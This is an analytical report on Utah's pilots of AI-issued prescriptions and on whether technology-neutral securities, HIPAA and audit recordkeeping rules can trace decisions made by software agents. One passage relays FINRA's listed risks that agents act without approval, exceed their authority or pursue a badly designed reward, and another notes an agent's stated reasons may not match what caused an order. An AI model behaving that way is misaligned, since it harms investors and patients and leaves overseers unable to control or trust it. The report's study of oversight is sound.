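Utah is trying these designs one after another with real patients. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot is for adults, covers only topical treatments, excludes severe acne and runs until 5 October 2027. The system uses face scans and structured clinical data and can choose only from pre-approved treatment pathways.

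The pilot has three stages, and the published accounts of them differ. In both, physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician approving each prescription, then daily reviews after the fact in a stage covering 500 patients, then weekly reviews of a sample. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) relays the company's account, in which two physicians independently approve each of the early prescriptions. A physician then reviews every case at least weekly up to the 500th patient. After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, along with every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

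The binding version is in a schedule to the state's agreement, which the parties can amend in writing. Anyone who relies on the log to judge a prescription would therefore need the version in force on that day. These are the most that each stage's log could prove:

| Stage | What the log can prove about one prescription | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | One or two physicians approved it before the patient received it | Whether they would have chosen it without the AI's suggestion |
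| Up to the 500th patient | The AI issued it, and a physician looked at it later | Whether a physician would have allowed it beforehand |
| After that | The AI issued it under the state's programme | For most patients, whether any physician ever saw it |

According to Lund, moving to the next stage requires 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. With 100 prescriptions, the first two tests are loose. If physicians disagreed with five of the 100, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10 percent. Even if none of the 100 patients had a serious event, the true rate could be nearly 3 percent. That is probably acceptable for acne creams, which are low-risk, but would not be for blood thinners.

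Nolla Health says clinicians agree with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations in real cases. This could mean the AI is usually right or that clinicians usually accept what it suggests. The company could test this by having its two physicians choose treatments for some patients before they see the AI's choice. If the physicians agreed with each other 85 percent of the time working alone, but agreed with the AI 96 percent of the time after seeing its suggestion, much of the agreement with the AI would probably be deference.

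In the second stage, the timing of each entry matters because a physician may mark a case as correct when the patient has already used the cream for six days. If the system stores that mark in the same field as the earlier approvals, a later reader would think a physician had authorised the prescription.

The third stage can detect patterns but will miss many single errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong. A 10 percent sample would miss all five about 59 percent of the time. Side-effect reviews would catch some of them, but only if patients reported the problem. The company says the first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third couldn't begin before late December 2026.

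In a second Utah pilot, Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests before they go out, the next 1,000 afterward, and then random samples each month. The department lists agreement rates of over 98 percent for the first step and over 99 percent for the second. The early stages are stricter than those of the acne pilot, although this pilot never starts a patient on a new drug.

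According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request after about three months. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its system and the clinicians disagreed and rated them from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are more useful than an agreement rate, which counts dangerous and trivial disagreements equally.

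Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They objected that the state had not consulted the board, and that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The second objection is a strong argument against judging the pilot only by how often reviewers agree with the AI. A renewal gives a doctor a chance to notice that the patient has changed, and a reviewer who sees only the request can agree with the AI every time and still miss the change.

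Someone also has to be the prescriber. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (July 2026) reported that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah had waived those requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. But Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asks whether the acne system is a medical device that needs FDA review, and whether only a licensed human may prescribe. If a court decided that federal law requires a human prescriber, the company would still be liable, but the log would contain no physician's name for most prescriptions in the third stage.

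## Whether technology-neutral rules are enough

Most recordkeeping rules are technology-neutral: they state a duty and leave the choice of tool to the firm. Rule 17a-3, for example, requires a memorandum of each order, whether a clerk writes the order on paper, a broker types it or a software agent sends it. Brokerages therefore needed no waiver to let agents trade, whereas Utah had to waive legal requirements before software could issue prescriptions.

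### The case for neutrality

FINRA says that its rules are intended to be technologically neutral and that they apply to generative AI just as they apply to any other technology. A firm therefore can't escape a duty by handing the work to an agent, and existing rules cover a new technology from the start. Suppose the brokerage agent steers customers into the firm's own funds because the firm earns more on them. Financial Planning's *Advisors love AI, but most are scared of the compliance risks* reports that it makes little difference to regulators whether a conflict of interest came from AI, so the firm would have to address this one either way.

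Detailed rules also go out of date. Until 2023, Rule 17a-4 required broker-dealers to keep electronic records in write-once storage, long after other systems could protect them. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has made a similar argument about what companies disclose to investors. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address* quotes him as saying that prescriptive mandates "are not the answer to every emerging technology", and that a new required item for each one would obscure more than it revealed. Adding required log fields for each new technology could have the same effect. A rule written for chatbots in 2023 would probably have listed the prompt and the reply but left out tool calls, stored notes and sub-agents.

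SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce would make an exception to technology-neutral rules only for problems "specifically tied to AI", according to InvestmentNews' *AI is no longer a side story for the advisory industry*. Shared logins would not qualify, because ordinary programs share them too. An agent that makes different decisions from identical inputs comes closer to qualifying.

Supporters of neutrality also argue that the securities industry has absorbed new technology before. Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, gave an example in a speech on 3 February 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Investment Management*. He said firms had dealt with concerns about algorithmic and quantitative models through common disclosures and accepted compliance practices, according to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications*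 (2026).

Daly didn't preview any new rules in that speech. Simpson Thacher's *Daly Discusses the Future of E-Delivery* (2026) says he encouraged firms to send feedback or request no-action letters, in which SEC staff say they won't recommend enforcement against a firm based on the facts it describes. In October, The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reported that the SEC's investment management director told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI.

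The advice not to wait is sound, because a firm's existing duties already apply to its agents. Advisor Perspectives (2026) adds that firms setting up AI governance now can choose their own framework and timetable, while those that wait will do it in response to an examiner's finding. But the advice doesn't cover what a firm should log.

### What it took to absorb email and algorithms

Daly's own speech weakens the argument from history. Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue* quotes him describing "a lost generation of limited progress" on delivering documents to investors electronically. The SEC still had not adopted a comprehensive rule on it, and advisers remained confused about their recordkeeping rule. In July the SEC proposed Regulation E-Delivery, which would make electronic delivery the default. The regulation would replace a framework that has rested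 on guidance for decades (Williams, 2026, *How SEC's e-delivery rule could cut paperwork, costs for advisors*).

Firms have incurred more than $2.2 billion in penalties for failing to keep business messages, by SIFMA's count. Law360's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers* (2026) reports that two trade groups cited those cases in May as evidence that the advisers' rule doesn't suit the technology advisers now use. The groups added that AI worsens the problem by multiplying the amount and types of data. A defender of technology-neutral rules could reply that the rule was clear enough and the firms simply failed to save the messages. That reply is fair for text messages but not for AI prompts, which may not count as communications.

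Trading algorithms are the closest precedent for agents. As these programs took over tasks from people, regulators and exchanges kept their technology-neutral rules and added specific ones. The SEC required automatic limits on orders in 2010, CME required a marker for automated orders in 2011, and FINRA began registering the people who design trading algorithms in 2017. European firms have had to identify the algorithm behind a trade since 2018.

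### What the rules take for granted

FINRA itself has named the assumption that agents may upset. In a post published early in 2026, Ruppert wrote that agents may lack "the transparency and predictability that traditional supervisory and governance practices assume". The post repeats a list of risks from FINRA's 2026 oversight report:

- agents may act without a person validating or approving the action
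- they may exceed their user's scope and authority
- long chains of reasoning may make outcomes hard to trace or explain
- they may store, disclose or misuse sensitive data
- general-purpose agents may lack knowledge of the industry
- a poorly designed reward may lead an agent to decisions that hurt investors, firms or markets
- they share the other faults of generative AI, such as bias and invented facts

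Several of these problems also occur with people. A new employee may lack knowledge or mishandle data, and a commission is a badly designed reward that encourages excessive trading. Brokerages already have rules for those problems. Acting without approval, exceeding authority and leaving no traceable reasons matter more for records because they affect whether a reviewer can establish who decided what and why.

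A defender of technology-neutral rules can accept Ruppert's sentence, since it is about supervisory practices, not rules, and conclude that firms should change their practices. FINRA takes roughly this view. It suggests that firms may need supervision specific to the type and scope of the agent, and lists questions for them to consider, such as how to monitor an agent's access and where to put a person in the loop. But Ruppert's post disclaims any new requirement or interpretation, so firms do not have FINRA's answers to these questions.

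The wording of the rules makes it harder to argue that technology-neutral rules are enough. FINRA's discretion rule refers to a "stated individual", its supervision rule covers "each associated person", and the PCAOB's standard addresses the competence of the "person performing the control". These rules are neutral about the tools a person uses, such as paper or email, but that neutrality does not necessarily extend to an agent that takes over part of the person's role.

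Officials sometimes use remarks to address what the rules leave out. In a January speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026) discussed how advisers vote their clients' shares. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that he approved of language models and agents as aids. He also said that AI which can carry out its own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgment. That limit is sensible, but it isn't in the text of the recordkeeping rule, which requires documents that record the basis for a vote but doesn't require them to name the person or software that made the decision.

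### Which duties still work

To check whether a duty still works when an agent does the job, a firm can suppose the agent did it badly and ask whether the usual evidence would show this. For some duties it would, and for others it would only if the log held more than the rule requires. In the worst cases, the usual test gives the same result whether or not the agent did its job.

| | Securities | HIPAA | SOX and audits |
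|---|---|---|---|
| The duty carries over unchanged | Remove or disclose conflicts of interest | Don't send a patient's data to the wrong insurer | Certify that a report contains no untrue statement of a material fact |
| The log needs new content | The order memorandum needs the agent, its version and the check against the mandate | The access log needs the agent, the requester and the work item | The evidence for a control needs the model version, the instructions and every change to them |
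| The usual test no longer measures anything | Rerunning an old report on account activity | Checking access logs for shared surnames and unusual volume | Testing an automated control once and relying on it for years |

The duties that stay the same when software agents act concern results. A false figure makes an annual report inaccurate whether a clerk or an agent posted it, and the officers who certify the report can't excuse the error by blaming the software.

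Duties that need new log content are a bigger problem, because the firm can comply fully and still fail to serve the rule's purpose. The order memorandum for the 1,000 shares only has to name the broker responsible for the account. An examiner looking for excessive trading could therefore blame her for purchases she didn't learn of until the next morning, and nothing in the file would show the mistake.

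Some of the tests that no longer measure anything are easier for a firm to replace than others. Ruppert lists surveillance agents, which look for market manipulation and insider trading, among the types that firms are exploring. Suppose a surveillance agent also wrote a brokerage's reports on unusual account activity and flagged 40 accounts in March. If the firm discards the report, as Rule 17a-4 allows, a rerun a year later might flag 36 of the same accounts and five others. An examiner would learn little from the rerun about whether the firm ignored a warning about one customer.

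The rule's fallback is to hand over the parameters used to produce a report. This works for a filter that flags anyone with more than 20 trades a month, because an examiner can apply the same threshold. An agent's instructions don't determine its output in the same way, so the only solution is to keep the original report.

Hospitals have more freedom because the Security Rule requires them to review their logs regularly but doesn't specify how. A hospital can replace the surname test with a comparison between the charts an agent opened and the requests it was working on. This is the advantage of a technology-neutral rule, since nobody has to amend it. But a hospital that keeps running the old tests every week can also show HHS records of regular reviews, even though those reviews reveal almost nothing about the agent.

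The manufacturer's auditor gets the least help from the text. The PCAOB's standard permits benchmarking for automated controls but doesn't require it. A careful auditor will decline to benchmark an agent, but one who has to keep the fee down can cite the standard to justify benchmarking it.

Technology-neutral rules rarely prevent a firm from keeping good evidence about its agents. But they also allow firms to keep poor evidence, and the firms most likely to do so are the ones examiners most need to understand.

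### Regulators that wrote something specific

US bank regulators had an obvious opportunity to address software agents in April 2026, when they replaced their guidance on model risk. This is the risk that a bank relies on a faulty or misused model, for example to score loans. The earlier guidance, SR 11-7 from 2011, relied on staff independent of a model's developers to check that the model was conceptually sound, monitor it in use and compare its outputs with what happened.

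The replacement guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, excludes agents. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, explains that generative and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes deterministic, rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It covers software between these two categories, such as a statistical model that estimates how likely a borrower is to default.

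If a bank uses a language model to propose transactions and a rule engine to decide on them, both could fall outside the guidance, the model because it is agentic and the engine because it is deterministic. This matters less than it might seem because the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and banks will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. The agencies also said in April that they planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

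Commentators disagree about what the exclusion means. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers now have to sort out agents for themselves. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, replies that the agencies left agents out because the technology moves too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks still need controls. The guidance's wording favours the second view. The next sentence of the same footnote, quoted in Roval AI's vendor blog post *SR 26-2 lands*, states that a bank's own risk management should guide its controls on anything the guidance doesn't cover. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also describes agents as outside only the "formal scope". The two opinion pieces agree that, in practice, each bank decides for itself what evidence to keep.

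Other governments have said more:

| Text | Date | Does it cover an agent? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | April 2026 | No | Nothing specific to agents |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Adopted 2024, applies in phases | Only in high-risk uses, which don't include algorithmic trading | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
| Briefing on algorithmic trading from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) | 26 February 2026 | Yes, if it trades | Governance and explainability, with the firm responsible for vendors' algorithms |
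| Guideline E-23, from Canada's regulator of banks and insurers | Published September 2025, effective May 2027 | Yes, as an AI model | A risk rating for each model, which sets how closely the institution reviews it |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a rule on agent logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, and Article 19 sets the minimum time those logs must be kept. These duties were due to apply to listed uses such as credit scoring from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

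The logging duty has limited value for the brokerage agent. Ren and colleagues think it may not reach a trading agent directly, because algorithmic trading isn't on the Act's list. Article 12 specifies fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. Other logs must be good enough to identify risks and monitor the system, and the developer decides what that means. Six months would also be too short for a US examiner, who may ask about an order three years later. Financial institutions, however, keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

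ESMA's briefing deals with trading itself. According to Ren and colleagues, it keeps firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy from others and treats the AI Act's duties as additions to the existing European rules on algorithmic trading, which also require a way to shut an algorithm down. So a brokerage couldn't excuse a bad trade by showing that its vendor had replaced the model overnight. The expectation that algorithms be explainable is harder to apply, because an agent's explanation of an order may not match what caused it.

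Under Canada's guideline, an institution rates each model's risk by its vulnerabilities and how much its failure would matter, and reviews higher-risk models more often and in more depth. British bank regulators apply a similar approach to any model that informs business decisions. Ren and colleagues point out that this is difficult with agents because their documented use can lag behind their actual use. Suppose a bank rates an agent as low risk because it proposes one small trade a week. Someone then changes its instructions so that it proposes 40 a day, but its documentation stays the same.

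They propose basing the rating on what the agent does, including which tools it calls, which data it reads, how often it acts, how large its orders are and how often people override it. A change in any of these could trigger a new review. Firms would have a practical reason to keep good logs, since the rating would depend on them. However, none of the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed rates an agent this way.

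None of these texts sets a record format for agents or gives examiners a way to test an agent's account of its own decision.

### More guidance

Daly generally prefers guidance to new rules. Proskauer's *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation-Forward Agenda* describes how his division dropped an old limit on certain funds' private investments and issued a staff bulletin instead of rules that might not work in every situation. Staff could publish guidance on agents within months. It could settle, for example, whether a shared service account's code is enough to identify who entered an order, or whether a firm should keep the trace of an agent run that ended in a trade.

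One objection is that guidance tends to become more rigid over time. The 2011 guidance on model risk wasn't meant as a checklist, but Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports complaints that it was applied more prescriptively than intended, especially at community banks. Under the new version, nobody will criticise a bank for ignoring the guidance, which avoids this problem but also removes much of the reason to follow it. Guidance can also outlast the technology it was written for, as the guidance on electronic delivery did. And agency staff can't use guidance to change words such as "individual" in a rule.

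No-action letters have a further weakness with agents. The staff's promise depends on the facts the firm described, and the agent may no longer match that description if the vendor updates the model or the firm rewrites the agent's instructions.

### A standard record format

Ren and colleagues would like their decision record for a single order to become a standard. Engineers could build on OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of conventions for software monitoring, which already defines standard entries for agents and tool calls. But it lacks fields that finance needs, such as the time at which a price was accurate and the intent behind an order.

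A common log format would help regulators more than it would help any single firm. An examiner could compare agents across brokerages and look for groups of agents that trade in the same direction, which no firm's own records can show. Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026) reports that the SEC set up a task force in August 2025 to develop AI tools for its own work, including risk assessments. Such tools read uniform data far more easily than 3,000 firms' private log formats.

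The main objection to a standard record format is that it is too early. Ren and colleagues cite research in which telemetry shaped by current conventions was much better at detecting that an agent had failed than at locating where the failure began. Standardising those conventions now could lock in that weakness. Firms would also fill in the fields with whatever their systems produce. A required "reason" field would contain the agent's stated reasoning, which would look more authoritative in a standard form than in a log file.

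CME's marker for automated orders has lasted since 2011, probably because it records only whether an order was automated. A format with a short required core, covering the agent's identifier, its version, the principal and the authorisation, would last longer than a complete schema. The other fields could stay voluntary until researchers know which ones reviewers use. A format won't improve records at firms that choose not to adopt it, and will do little at firms that fill in only part of it, as a hospital can with AuditEvent.

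### Amending the rules

Only an amendment can change what the text requires. The SEC plans to revisit both of its main recordkeeping rules, though neither item on its agenda mentions agents. Regulators have reason to be wary of a separate rule for AI. The SEC came closest to one in 2023, when it proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive data analytics. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Critics had complained that its definition of the technology was broad enough to include spreadsheets. A definition of "agent" would be too narrow, because a vendor could redesign its product to fall just outside it.

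Ben Marzouk, a securities lawyer quoted by Financial Planning, suggests that the SEC could take the narrower step of stating expressly that the existing standards of conduct apply to AI, though he doubts that it has much interest in doing even that. Such a rule would be safe but add little, since the standards already apply.

Changing the words that assume a human actor would be more useful. Rule 17a-3 could require a record of the person or program that chose the order. The audit-trail option in Rule 17a-4 could require the identity of whoever or whatever changed a record, instead of the "individual". The PCAOB could limit benchmarking to controls that treat similar transactions the same way, whatever technology they use. None of these changes mentions AI, so the rules would stay technology-neutral and would also apply whether a person or a program acts. European trade reports already have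 a field for the person or algorithm behind an investment decision, and it can identify an agent without amendment.

Even a small amendment leaves hard questions, such as whether an agent with a new prompt counts as a new program. Amendments are also slow. HHS's proposal on identifiers for software, for example, has been delayed. And each new field costs every firm money, including the many brokerages that have no agents, unless those brokerages may leave it blank.
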